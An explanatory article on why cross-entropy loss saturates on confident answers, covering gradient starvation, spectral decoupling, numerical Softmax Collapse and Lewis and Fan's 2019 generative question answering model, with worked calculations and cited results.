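# Do Models Stop Learning from Questions They Already Answer Confidently? Saturating Losses and the Generative Alternative

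## How a question answering model learns, and what it means for a loss to saturate

In question answering, a machine learning model receives a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. It usually also receives a context, such as a paragraph or a photograph, that contains the information it needs. Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model answers a collection of example questions well.

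A high score on this task can be misleading, because a model may reach it by exploiting simple regularities in the examples. In *Generative Question Answering*, Mike Lewis and Angela Fan of Facebook AI Research (2019) attributed this partly to the loss function, the formula that measures during training how bad an answer is. They argued that the usual loss saturates, meaning that once any clue makes the right answer likely, the model learns little more from that example. They instead trained a model to generate the question from the answer. Evaluating their argument requires some vocabulary and a little calculus.

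### From a training example to a gradient

A training example consists of a question q, a context c and the right answer a. One context that Lewis and Fan use is a passage about gravity. It mentions Isaac Newton, whose work identified gravity as a universal force, and Galileo, who helped describe how objects fall. A suitable question would be "Who identified gravity as a universal force?", with "Isaac Newton" as the right answer and "Galileo" as a tempting wrong one.

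For each candidate answer the model computes a raw score, called a logit and written z. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose Newton and Galileo are the only candidates, with logits of 2.2 and 0. Newton gets a probability of 0.9 and Galileo 0.1. The margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the wrong answer's, here 2.2.

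The standard loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the right answer:

L = −log p

*Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), uses the example of a film review that a model gives a 0.70 chance of being positive. If the review is positive, the loss is 0.36. If it is negative, the model has given the right label a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is 1.2. The loss falls to 0 as the model becomes certain of the right answer and grows without limit as it becomes certain of a wrong one. Heintz (2026) explains in a lecture at Linköping University that language models train on the same loss, with the next word of the text as the right answer at each step.

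Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope measures how quickly the loss rises as that parameter increases. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step against its slope, then repeats with other examples. The step size is the slope times a constant called the learning rate. The algorithm usually averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step.

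How hard does one example push? Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L = −z_a + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_a is the logit of the right answer. The slope of the first term with respect to z_a is −1. The slope of the second is exp(z_a) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is p again. So

∂L/∂z_a = p − 1

This number is negative whenever p is below 1, so gradient descent raises the right answer's logit, in proportion to 1 − p. For a wrong answer k, the slope is p(k), so gradient descent lowers that logit. The slopes for all the wrong answers also add up to 1 − p.

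The parameters deeper inside the network affect the loss only through the logits. By the chain rule, each parameter's gradient is a sum of these same errors, each multiplied by its logit's sensitivity to that parameter. In logistic regression, the simplest classifier of this type, the sensitivity is the value of the input feature. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step for a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. All weights start at zero, so p is 0.5, and the gradients on the two word-count weights are −1.5 and −1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to 0.15 and 0.10. If p had already been 0.99, the gradients would have been −0.03 and −0.02, and the steps one fiftieth as long.

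### Saturation in numbers

The table gives the loss and the size of the gradient on the right answer's logit at four levels of confidence. The last column gives the margin that produces each level when there are only two candidate answers.

| Probability of the right answer, p | Loss, −log p | Gradient size, 1 − p | Margin with two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
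| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

A loss saturates when it flattens, and its gradient shrinks, as the model grows confident in the right answer. Beyond p = 0.9, the gradient falls by a factor of ten with each additional 2.3 to 2.4 units of margin.

In exact arithmetic the gradient never reaches zero, because p equals 1 only if the margin is infinite. Computers round, so with two candidates the computed p becomes exactly 1 at a margin of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic, but both margins are far larger than any in the table. Lewis and Fan are idealising when they write that a confident answer leaves "no incentive for further learning on the example", because a little incentive remains and training runs for many steps.

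The loss also saturates only when the model is confident and right. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, the example pushes with a force of 0.99, almost the maximum. That equals the combined force of 99 examples at p = 0.99.

### Shortcuts and the examples that expose them

Visual question answering pairs questions with photographs. Lewis and Fan give the example "What colour is the grass?", which a model can learn to answer with "green" without considering the image. Suppose the grass is green in 99 of every 100 training photographs that come with this question. A model that reads only the question can then assign "green" a probability of 0.99. On each photograph of green grass, its loss is about 0.010 and its gradient is 0.01.

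Here the wording of the question is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when the data change. Much of the literature calls shortcuts "spurious features". The model will still answer "green" when shown a lawn after a long drought. The colour of the grass in the photograph is a core feature, which determines or reliably predicts the answer wherever the task arises. The shortcut gives the right answer on majority examples, here the training photographs of green grass, and the wrong answer on minority examples, the few that show brown grass.

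Other tasks have shortcuts too. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the training sentences often used words like "never" and "nobody" in contradictions, so a negation word predicts the label "contradiction" even where the meaning does not support it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces Waterbirds, a dataset made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut.

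Average accuracy can hide a model's dependence on a shortcut, since minority examples are rare by definition. Researchers therefore divide the test examples into groups by label and shortcut (waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, and so on) and measure accuracy in each. The lowest of these figures is the worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for neural networks with ordinary training on average loss:

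| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Training examples | Examples in smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

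The smallest group in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is blond men. The network identified hair colour correctly nearly 95% of the time overall, but less than half the time on its worst group.

On the training data, these networks classified at least 99.9% of even the worst group correctly, and their weakness on rare examples appeared only on new data. A follow-up by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, describes such behaviour as memorising, in which a large enough network can apply the shortcut to the majority and fit each exception using patterns that do not carry over to new cases. A network can therefore reach a training loss near zero while relying heavily on a shortcut.

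One weakness of worst-group accuracy is that somebody has to know the shortcut to define the groups. The result can also change when the mix of examples inside a group changes. In experiments from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one existing method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group shifted.

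### Discriminative and generative losses

The cross-entropy loss described above scores only the answer, given everything else:

discriminative loss = −log p(a | q, c)

The vertical bar means "given". A loss of this type is discriminative, because it rewards a model only for telling the right answer from the wrong ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Logistic Regression*, illustrate this with pictures of dogs and cats. If every dog in the training pictures wears a collar and no cat does, a discriminative model can separate the two by the collar and learn almost nothing else about either animal. A generative model has to learn what dogs and cats look like, well enough in principle to draw one. It labels a new picture according to whether its model of dogs or its model of cats fits better.

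A generative loss, accordingly, also scores the input. In question answering the input it scores is the question. The loss that Lewis and Fan use is

generative loss = −log p(a | c) − Σ_t log p(q_t | a, c, earlier words of q)

where q_t is the word at position t in the question. Each word contributes a cross-entropy term of its own, with its own gradient of p − 1. Being sure that the answer is "green" does not by itself make the word "grass" easy to predict. The context stays to the right of the bar throughout, so this loss does not require a model to generate the photograph or the paragraph. With a generative classifier, such as those that Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) test in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, there is no separate context, and the model has to account for the entire image or text given its label.

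A model that has learned to predict questions from answers still has to answer questions. Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability theory, turns the one into the other:

p(a | q, c) = p(q | a, c) × p(a | c) / p(q | c)

The prior, p(a | c), is the probability of the answer before the model reads the question. The likelihood, p(q | a, c), is the probability of the question if that answer is right. The denominator is the same for every candidate answer, so it does not affect their ranking. The model multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate and returns the answer with the largest product.

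Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, apply the rule to a small example. Naive Bayes is an old generative classifier that treats the words of a text as independent given the label. The training data are five short film reviews, three negative and two positive, and the new review is "predictable with no fun". The classifier ignores "with" because it occurs in none of the five. For the negative label, the prior of 3/5 times the likelihood of the remaining words is 0.000061. For the positive label, the prior of 2/5 times the likelihood is 0.000032. The classifier chooses "negative", with a probability of roughly two thirds after the two products are scaled to add up to 1.

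If a model had the true probabilities, both approaches would give the same answer, because Bayes' rule is exact. Real models estimate those probabilities from limited data, and the two losses encourage them to learn different things.

The word "generative" can mislead here because it often just means that a system writes text. *A Generative Approach to Question Answering* (Mitra, 2017) and *Multi-Style Generative Reading Comprehension* (Nishida, Saito and colleagues, 2019) both use it for models that compose answers in their own words. In the sense that matters for saturation, such a model has a discriminative loss if training scores only the answer. The same is true of a chatbot that writes long, fluent replies, if only the words of those replies count towards the loss.

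Lewis and Fan's proposal rests on two claims. The first is that a model stops learning from an example once it is confident in the right answer, which is open to question because the gradient never quite vanishes. The second is that changing the loss makes models more robust, so that they still answer correctly when the shortcut fails. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, since a generative loss might help for reasons unrelated to saturation.

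## The argument that confident answers end learning

Lewis and Fan state their claim about saturation more strongly in their abstract than in their introduction. In the introduction, they write that over-fitting to biases is "partly caused" by discriminative losses. In the abstract, they drop the qualification and write that models can overfit "because their loss function saturates when any clue makes the answer likely". Only the qualified version is worth defending, since a saturating loss does no harm unless the data also contain a shortcut that the model learns early.

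They illustrate the claim with an example from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The passage is about a James Bond film shot in Mexico City. The press had speculated that the film-makers changed the script to please the Mexican authorities, in return for up to $20 million in tax concessions and financial support. Producer Michael G. Wilson denied this. The question is which Bond producer would not confirm that the film had changed to accommodate the authorities.

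Wilson is the only producer in the passage, so a model can find him without using the rest of the question. Once it gives him a probability of 0.99, the gradient from this example falls to 0.01. But the unused words are the instructive ones, because connecting them with the passage requires working out what Wilson was denying, that denying something means not confirming it, and that "changed" paraphrases "altered". The model would need those skills if a passage had two producers and only one had issued a denial.

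Lewis and Fan's experiments measured accuracy on new questions but not gradients, so their account of the mechanism was an inference. Later experiments on real classifiers did measure gradients. Simple arithmetic shows why the account is plausible.

### A shortcut and a core feature in the same example

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, and the margin m is the sum of what two features contribute:

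m = w_s x_s + w_c x_c

Here x_s is the shortcut, x_c is the core feature, and the w's are the weights that the model learns. Let both features have the value 1 and favour the right answer. By the chain rule, the gradient on the core feature's weight is

∂L/∂w_c = −(1 − p) x_c, with 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^m)

The shortcut enters this formula only through m. At the start both weights are zero, p is 0.5, and the gradient on w_c has size 0.5. Suppose the model learns the shortcut first because it is easier to extract, as the wording of a question is easier to use than the contents of a photograph. When the shortcut alone gives a margin of 5, the gradient on w_c is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.0067, so gradient descent learns the core feature from this example about 75 times more slowly than at the start.

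The delay grows with the margin. If the shortcut favours the wrong answer on a test example with a strength of 5, the core feature must also contribute 5 for the model to break even. Without a shortcut in training, the core feature would reach that level in about 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With the shortcut's contribution fixed at 5, it would take about 219,000 steps, or 144 times as long. In practice, the shortcut's weight would also keep growing, which would push the break-even point further away.

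This calculation uses only majority examples. On a minority example, the same shortcut gives a margin of −5 and a gradient of 0.993, so the argument is strongest when minority examples are absent or very rare.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a small network with one hidden layer that separates two classes. Every example of the first class contains feature 1, but only a fraction f also contain feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the second class, so either one is enough to identify an example of the first class.

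Let u₁ and u₂ measure how strongly the network has learned to detect the two features, and let v be the positive weight that connects the detector to the output. Under gradient descent with very small steps, they grow at the rates

u₁′ = f v / (1 + exp(v(u₁ + u₂))) + (1 − f) v / (1 + exp(v u₁))

u₂′ = f v / (1 + exp(v(u₁ + u₂)))

The fractions have the same form as 1/(1 + e^m) above. The denominator of u₂′ has u₁ in an exponent, so progress on the common feature exponentially slows progress on the rare one.

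Tachet des Combes and colleagues then asked how well the network would classify an example that contains only feature 2. Suppose training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on every example of the first class, and feature 2 occurs in a tenth of them. They proved that the network's confidence on the new example is at most 72%. If feature 2 occurs in only one in a hundred, the limit is 52%, barely above chance.

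However, much of this result is due to one feature being rarer. Even if the gradient never shrank, u₂ would grow only f times as fast as u₁, and the network would reach the same stopping point with about 72% confidence in the rarer feature. Saturation lowers that confidence further. It is also the reason to stop training, since a network that is 99.99% confident has almost no loss left to reduce.

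The same researchers also trained a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. It classified 100% of the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The network had evidently relied on brightness, even though it could have learned from whiskers and ears. The result fits gradient starvation, but it would also fit any other theory in which networks favour the easiest feature, because the experiment did not vary the loss.

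*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formally defined the term and argued that starvation is a leading cause of networks relying on some features at the expense of others, a stronger claim than Lewis and Fan's "partly".

When a network is extremely wide, its parameters move so little during training that its output is almost a linear function of them. To simplify their theory, Pezeshki and colleagues study this linearised network on a task with two classes. They use singular value decomposition to break the table of how each example's output responds to each parameter into independent directions. These directions are the theory's "features", and they need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as colour or shape. Feature j has a strength s_j and a response r_j, which measures how much the network has come to use it.

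Writing r_j* for the response at the end of training, they say that feature i starves feature j if

dr_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

In other words, making one feature stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to the other.

Training in this theory includes weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² that keeps the parameters θ small, where λ sets how strong the penalty is. Training ends where the push from the examples balances the pull of the penalty. At that point

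r_j* = (s_j² / λ) Σ_i U_ij (1 − p_i)

where U_ij is the weight of feature j in example i, and p_i is the probability the network gives to the right answer on that example. The factor 1 − p_i is the gradient size from the worked example. A feature thus ends up with a large response only if the examples that contain it are still pushing.

Theorem 2 applies this to two coupled features. Feature 1 dominates one group of examples and feature 2 dominates another, but each also has a small weight, of size δ, in the other's group. The theorem states that if s₁² > s₂², then

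dr₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

so the stronger feature starves the weaker one. The effect runs through the coupling. Strengthening feature 1 makes the network more confident on the examples that feature 2 dominates, and this shrinks the 1 − p that feature 2 depends on.

The proof keeps only first-order terms in δ, so strictly it covers only weak coupling. Pezeshki and colleagues also solved a small case numerically with δ = 0.6. When they held s₂ at 2 and raised s₁ from 2 to 6, the response to feature 2 fell.

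A more important limitation is that the theorem describes where training ends under weight decay, while Lewis and Fan's claim is about how learning slows during training. Without weight decay, training a linear model on data it can separate has no finite end point, because the loss keeps falling as the margins grow. The theorem still supports the core of their argument, because 1 − p is the factor that becomes small in both cases.

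### Spectral decoupling

If excess confidence in one feature starves the others, then a penalty on confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the network's logits, a method they call spectral decoupling. For two classes with one logit per example, the squared logit equals the squared margin, and the loss becomes

L = Σ_i [ log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + (λ/2) m_i² ]

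Under weight decay, the equations for the examples' values of 1 − p are tangled together. Each example's equation contains the others' values, multiplied by the squared feature strengths. When the penalty falls on the logits instead, a factor of 1/s_j² appears and cancels those strengths. The coupling disappears whatever its initial size, and each example settles independently where

1 − p_i = λ m_i

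With λ = 0.01, the penalty balances cross-entropy at a margin of about 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.97. If a shortcut has already pushed the margin to 5, cross-entropy still pushes it up with a force of 0.0067, but the penalty pushes it down with a force of 0.05. The penalty therefore keeps the shortcut's contribution from growing without limit.

In Pezeshki and colleagues' intuitive account, the network can reduce the loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Greater confidence in the old feature raises the logits of every example that contains it, which increases the penalty, so learning a new feature becomes the better option. The penalty also evens out the margins across examples, which has led to a rival explanation of why it works.

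Their simplest experiment uses points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, a standard test known as "two moons". A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed the crescents. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes with a gap of 0.1. After this change, the network separated the points using only their horizontal position. Spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary, but longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not. This is good evidence that an easy feature can stop a network from using a second one, because the network and its loss stayed the same while the data barely changed.

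They also tested the method on images:

| Task | Accuracy measured | Cross-entropy | With spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Test images with the colour cue reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.61% | 91.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | Images altered to fool the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |

In Colored MNIST, a network classifies handwritten digits by whether they are below 5. The digits are red or green, and colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the batch, but in only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can score at most 75%. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, while spectral decoupling reached 70.0% and 68.4%. Two earlier methods did about as well on the test images,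 with 67.1% and 68.7%, but they require knowing which batch each training image came from.

The researchers then showed the trained networks blank images with only the reversed colour. Both the ordinary network and the one with spectral decoupling scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. But only the ordinary network was completely certain of its answers. The other network's lower certainty allowed the digit's shape to outweigh the colour when both were present. This matches the theory well, since the penalty is supposed to add features rather than remove the shortcut.

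Two things weaken the result as evidence about starvation. The researchers tuned every method on the test data, which is usual for this task but, as they acknowledge, would not be possible in general. They present the figures only as a sign that the penalty can control which features a network learns. Colour also predicted the training labels better than shape did, with 80% or 90% accuracy against 75%. A network therefore relies on colour partly because colour is the better predictor, and it would do so even if its gradients never shrank.

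On CelebA, the celebrity photographs with few blond men, worst-group accuracy rose by almost as much. For this result, the researchers changed the penalty to (λ/2)(ŷ − γ)², which pulls the logit ŷ towards a value γ. They tuned λ and γ separately for blond and dark hair and chose the four values that gave the best worst-group accuracy. Choosing them this way requires knowing the groups, although training does not use them. The separate settings were also meant to deal with the shortage of blond examples, so some of the improvement may come from correcting that imbalance. The method of Sagawa and colleagues, which uses the group labels during training, reached 87.78%.

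### The chess book, and when starvation helps

Pezeshki and colleagues explain the problem with a thought experiment adapted from *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020). In a chess book, a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Either would give zero training loss, but only a network that had learned chess could handle a new book.

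In the original version, Parascandolo and colleagues use two second-hand chess books, one with red arrows and one with handwritten solutions, to argue for comparing sources. A reader couldn't learn about the arrows from the second book or the handwriting from the first, so a lesson that holds in both is more likely to be about chess. They propose updating a parameter only where the gradients from different sources mostly agree in sign. They blame the way training averages gradients, but they also list a cause much closer to Lewis and Fan's. Training stops once the loss is low enough, so anything the network has not learned by then stays unlearned.

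Pezeshki and colleagues hold that one book should be enough, because its positions already contain the information needed to learn chess. But a network that has learned the arrows "has no incentive for further learning", which is almost the same wording Lewis and Fan had used earlier. On this view, learning the arrows is fine as long as the network also learns chess.

They concede that starvation can be useful. If the strongest features also work on the test data, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from over-fitting to chance patterns in the training set. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had made the same point and suggested that starvation might help explain why neural networks generalise as well as they do. Neither group claims that more features are always better. Whether starvation does harm depends on whether the dominant feature still works when the data change, which the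 training loss does not measure.

### Is there really "no incentive"?

With some losses, confident answers literally end learning. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which Tachet des Combes and colleagues compared with cross-entropy, has a gradient of exactly zero once the margin m passes 1. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits only approaches zero as the error shrinks. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) proves that the gradient with respect to the parameters also approaches zero if the logits' sensitivity to the parameters stays within a fixed bound, because an example's gradient is then at most that bound times the size of its error.

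Small gradients also don't always produce small steps. The 75-fold slowdown assumes plain gradient descent, but many networks train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If every example is equally confident, the gradient and the average shrink together and the step stays about the same. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate that with Adam's usual settings the steps remain close to full size until the margin nears 18. But when a batch mixes confident and uncertain examples, Adam rescales their combined gradient, so a confident example still contributes much less than an uncertain one.

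Research on "grokking" provides direct evidence that a network can keep learning after it has mastered its training examples. In grokking, a network first memorises the training set and only much later begins to answer new examples correctly. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) studies this in small networks that learn arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. After these networks fit every training example, their accuracy on new examples can still rise from chance to near-perfect. They must have learned the rule from the gradients that Lewis and Fan's phrase implies amount to nothing.

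Yet Prieto and colleagues also found evidence for the saturation argument. After a network fits its training set, most of the remaining gradient points towards scaling up the logits, which makes the network more confident and lowers the loss without changing any predictions. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 is perfect alignment. When the researchers removed that part of the gradient, their networks generalised without the long delay.

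### When the gradient rounds to zero

Computer arithmetic can make it almost literally true that confident answers end learning. Prieto and colleagues called this effect Softmax Collapse, and Barron and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced it to the way standard software computes softmax and cross-entropy.

To avoid enormous numbers, the software subtracts the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials. If the right answer has the largest logit, its exponential becomes exactly 1, and the denominator of softmax becomes 1 + e^(−m). With more than two candidates, m compares the right answer's logit with all the wrong ones combined. A computer can store a very small e^(−m) accurately by itself, but it has only a fixed number of digits for a number near 1, so when e^(−m) is small enough, the sum rounds to 1. The computed probability p is then exactly 1, and both the loss and the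 gradient on the right answer's logit, p − 1, are 0.

Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derived the threshold from the number format. With b significant binary digits, the gradient disappears when m exceeds b ln 2:

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Margin at which the gradient becomes 0 | Exact gradient size at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
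| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 | 0.00000006 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

The bfloat16 threshold is slightly above the margin of 5 in the worked example. But networks that use bfloat16 for most calculations often compute the loss in 32 bits, in which case the 32-bit threshold applies.

A collapsed example still produces some gradient. The gradients on the wrong answers are small numbers that the software never adds to 1, so they stay accurate. Training keeps lowering the wrong answers' logits without raising the right answer's, and the gradients no longer sum to zero as they should.

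In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. When they set the gradients for the right answers to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way. Switching to a function that avoids the rounding let the networks generalise.

With Adam, collapse can also cause spikes in the loss. While the gradients are near zero, the running average that Adam uses to scale its steps shrinks. If an example then drops back below the threshold, its gradient reappears, and Adam divides it by a tiny number and takes a very large step. In one of Barron and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, such a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%.

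The fix rewrites p − 1 as −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)), which leaves the small number alone in the numerator, where rounding cannot erase it. Barron and colleagues changed the software to leave the largest logit out of the sum and never subtract 1 from a number close to 1. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, with the first answer right, standard code gives a gradient of zero, and the corrected code gives about −0.00000003. In the task with the spike, the corrected code reached 85% test accuracy. Maaz found that the code Barron and colleagues first published failed when all the other logits were effectively minus infinity, and they have since corrected it. They suspect that an AI agent introduced the fault while simplifying the code for the paper.

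In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often collapse happens in ordinary training. After they trained an image classifier for a million steps without weight decay, about half of its examples had a loss of exactly zero. In a language model with 110 million parameters, the same was true of roughly 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each training step, or 3%. Many of these tokens were nearly certain from their context, such as "org" in "example.org". Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

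Softmax Collapse is therefore a poor explanation for shortcuts in general. In 32-bit arithmetic, it removes gradients already below one ten-millionth, but the core feature in the worked example had lost most of its gradient by a margin of 5. Correcting the software restores the tiny gradients but doesn't prevent the earlier shrinkage, which comes from cross-entropy itself.

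## Generating the question from the answer: how the 2019 model works

Lewis and Fan kept cross-entropy but applied it to the question as well as the answer. Their model, GQA (for "generative question answering"), has one part for each term of this generative loss. An answer prior learns to predict the answer from the context, and a question decoder learns to predict the question, one word at a time, from the answer and the context. To answer a question, GQA combines the two by Bayes' rule.

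Lewis and Fan built one version for SQuAD's Wikipedia passages and another for CLEVR, a collection of images with automatically generated questions such as "Is the purple thing the same shape as the large gray rubber thing?"

### From the passage to the question

The text version starts with a language model that Lewis and Fan trained on Wikipedia articles. It consists of LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. One reads forwards and another backwards, and together they turn each word of the passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding words. "Force" therefore gets a different vector in a physics article than in one about the police. Lewis and Fan then froze the language model, so later training did not change its parameters. New layers on top adapt the vectors to question answering.

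Next, GQA processes the passage again for a particular answer. It adds numbers to each word's vector that record whether the word belongs to the answer and how far it is from the answer's start and end. Three more recurrent layers process the result, so the decoder receives a different version of the gravity passage for "Isaac Newton" than for "Galileo". Generative training needs this step only for the right answer, whereas discriminative training would have to repeat it for every wrong answer too, which would take a lot of computation.

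For images, a network already trained on photographs produces a 14 × 14 grid of vectors. A few extra layers process the grid and add each cell's position. Lewis and Fan kept this part simple and left the reasoning to the decoder.

The prior scores every possible answer without using the question. On SQuAD, an answer is a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage. Its score depends on the vectors of its first and last words and on its length, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The prior can learn that people tend to ask about names and dates, but not which name or date a particular question asks about.

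The decoder predicts each question word from the answer, the context and the earlier question words. It uses attention, a weighted average of the context's vectors, with weights that change for each question word. During training, it always receives the true earlier words rather than its own predictions, a practice known as teacher forcing.

Because the weights change, the decoder can take a new step of reasoning at every word. A short summary of the work by Facebook AI (2019) illustrates this with a question that begins "Is there a rubber". To predict the next word, "object", the model attends only to the rubber things in the image. As the question continues, its attention moves to the objects to the left of a rubber one. Some earlier models used a fixed number of reasoning steps, which could be too many for a short question and too few for a long one.

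Rare words are harder for a generative model than for a discriminative one. A model that reads a question can use an unfamiliar word's prefix or ending as a clue to its meaning, but a model that predicts the word has to pick it from a whole vocabulary. GQA therefore builds part of each word's vector from its letters. During training, it also restricts the vocabulary to common words plus any word that appears in the current batch of passages and questions.

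GQA can also copy a word from the passage. A small classifier estimates the probability p_copy that the next word is a copy, and the final probability combines both routes:

p(word) = p_copy × (attention on that word in the passage) + (1 − p_copy) × (softmax probability of that word)

To make copying easier, Lewis and Fan replaced a question word with a word from the passage if the two shared a stem or differed by only a few letters. This handles inflected forms and typing errors.

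In the last step, GQA searches for the answer among spans of up to 30 words. A 120-word passage contains 3,165 such spans, and running the decoder on every one would be slow, so GQA keeps the 250 that the prior ranks highest and scores the question under each. The right answer was among the 250 for more than 98.5% of validation questions, so discarding the other spans causes few of the model's errors.

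### A worked example

The gravity passage also gives the acceleration of falling objects near the Earth's surface, about 9.81 metres per second squared. To test robustness, researchers add a misleading sentence to such passages. Lewis and Fan show the example "Object falls about 5 times faster on Mars."

Suppose the question asks how fast an object falls on Earth, with 9.81 as the right answer and 5 as the distractor. The likelihoods below are invented and cover only three words of the question. Both answers have a prior of 0.5.

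| Question word | Likelihood under the right answer | Likelihood under the distractor | Training loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| falls | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Earth | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| All three | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 9.21 |

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The training loss uses only the likelihoods under the right answer.

"Object" and "falls" fit both answers equally well, so they don't affect the choice. "Earth" is ten times as likely under the right answer, and Bayes' rule gives

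p(right answer | q, c) = (0.5 × 0.0001) / (0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.00001) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

A discriminative model with the same confidence would have a loss of 0.095 and a gradient of 0.09 on the right answer's logit. In GQA, the loss on the three words is still 9.2 nats. With an ordinary softmax, the gradients on their logits would be 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. These gradients would be just as large if the passage contained no distractor and 9.81 were the obvious answer.

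### What the word "grass" should teach

Lewis and Fan argue that a model cannot assign high probability to the question "What colour is the grass?" without connecting the word "grass" to the image. The answer "green" is not enough to predict the question, which could equally be about a car or a door. A model that recognises grass in the photograph can predict the question better.

The size of this incentive depends on the data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the training questions that begin "What colour is the" and have the answer "green" are about grass. A decoder that ignores the image can then give "grass" a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. One that recognises a lawn might reach 0.9, for a loss of 0.11, so using the image reduces the loss by 0.59 nats. A discriminative model that already gives "green" a probability of 0.99 could reduce its loss by at most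 0.01.

But a decoder might recognise grass without checking its colour, learning only that the word "grass" is likely when the answer is "green" and the photograph contains a lawn. Given a photograph of a brown lawn, it could still assign the question a higher probability under "green" than under "brown", and so give the wrong answer. According to Facebook AI, the model is more likely to produce the grass question from "green" than from "blue", which is the original shortcut in reverse.

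Questions about cars and doors might help, because these come in many colours. To predict these questions, the decoder has to find an object in the image that matches the answer, and it might then do the same for grass. The generative loss rewards this skill but doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it to grass. Lewis and Fan used the grass question only as an illustration, and their image experiments were on CLEVR.

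### Word losses saturate too

The generative loss is itself a sum of cross-entropies, and each one flattens as its word becomes predictable. After "What colour is", the decoder can predict "the" without the image. Once it gives "the" a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that word's logit has a magnitude of 0.01, the same as for an answer predicted with the same probability.

A decoder can also predict words from superficial cues. In the James Bond question, "Mexican authorities" appears word for word in the passage, so the decoder can copy it without working out who denied what. It can also use distance. In the gravity passage, Lewis and Fan found that GQA gave higher probability to question words that appear near the candidate answer, such as "force" for Newton. This closeness sometimes reflects the meaning of the passage, but a nearby word can also belong to an unrelated statement.

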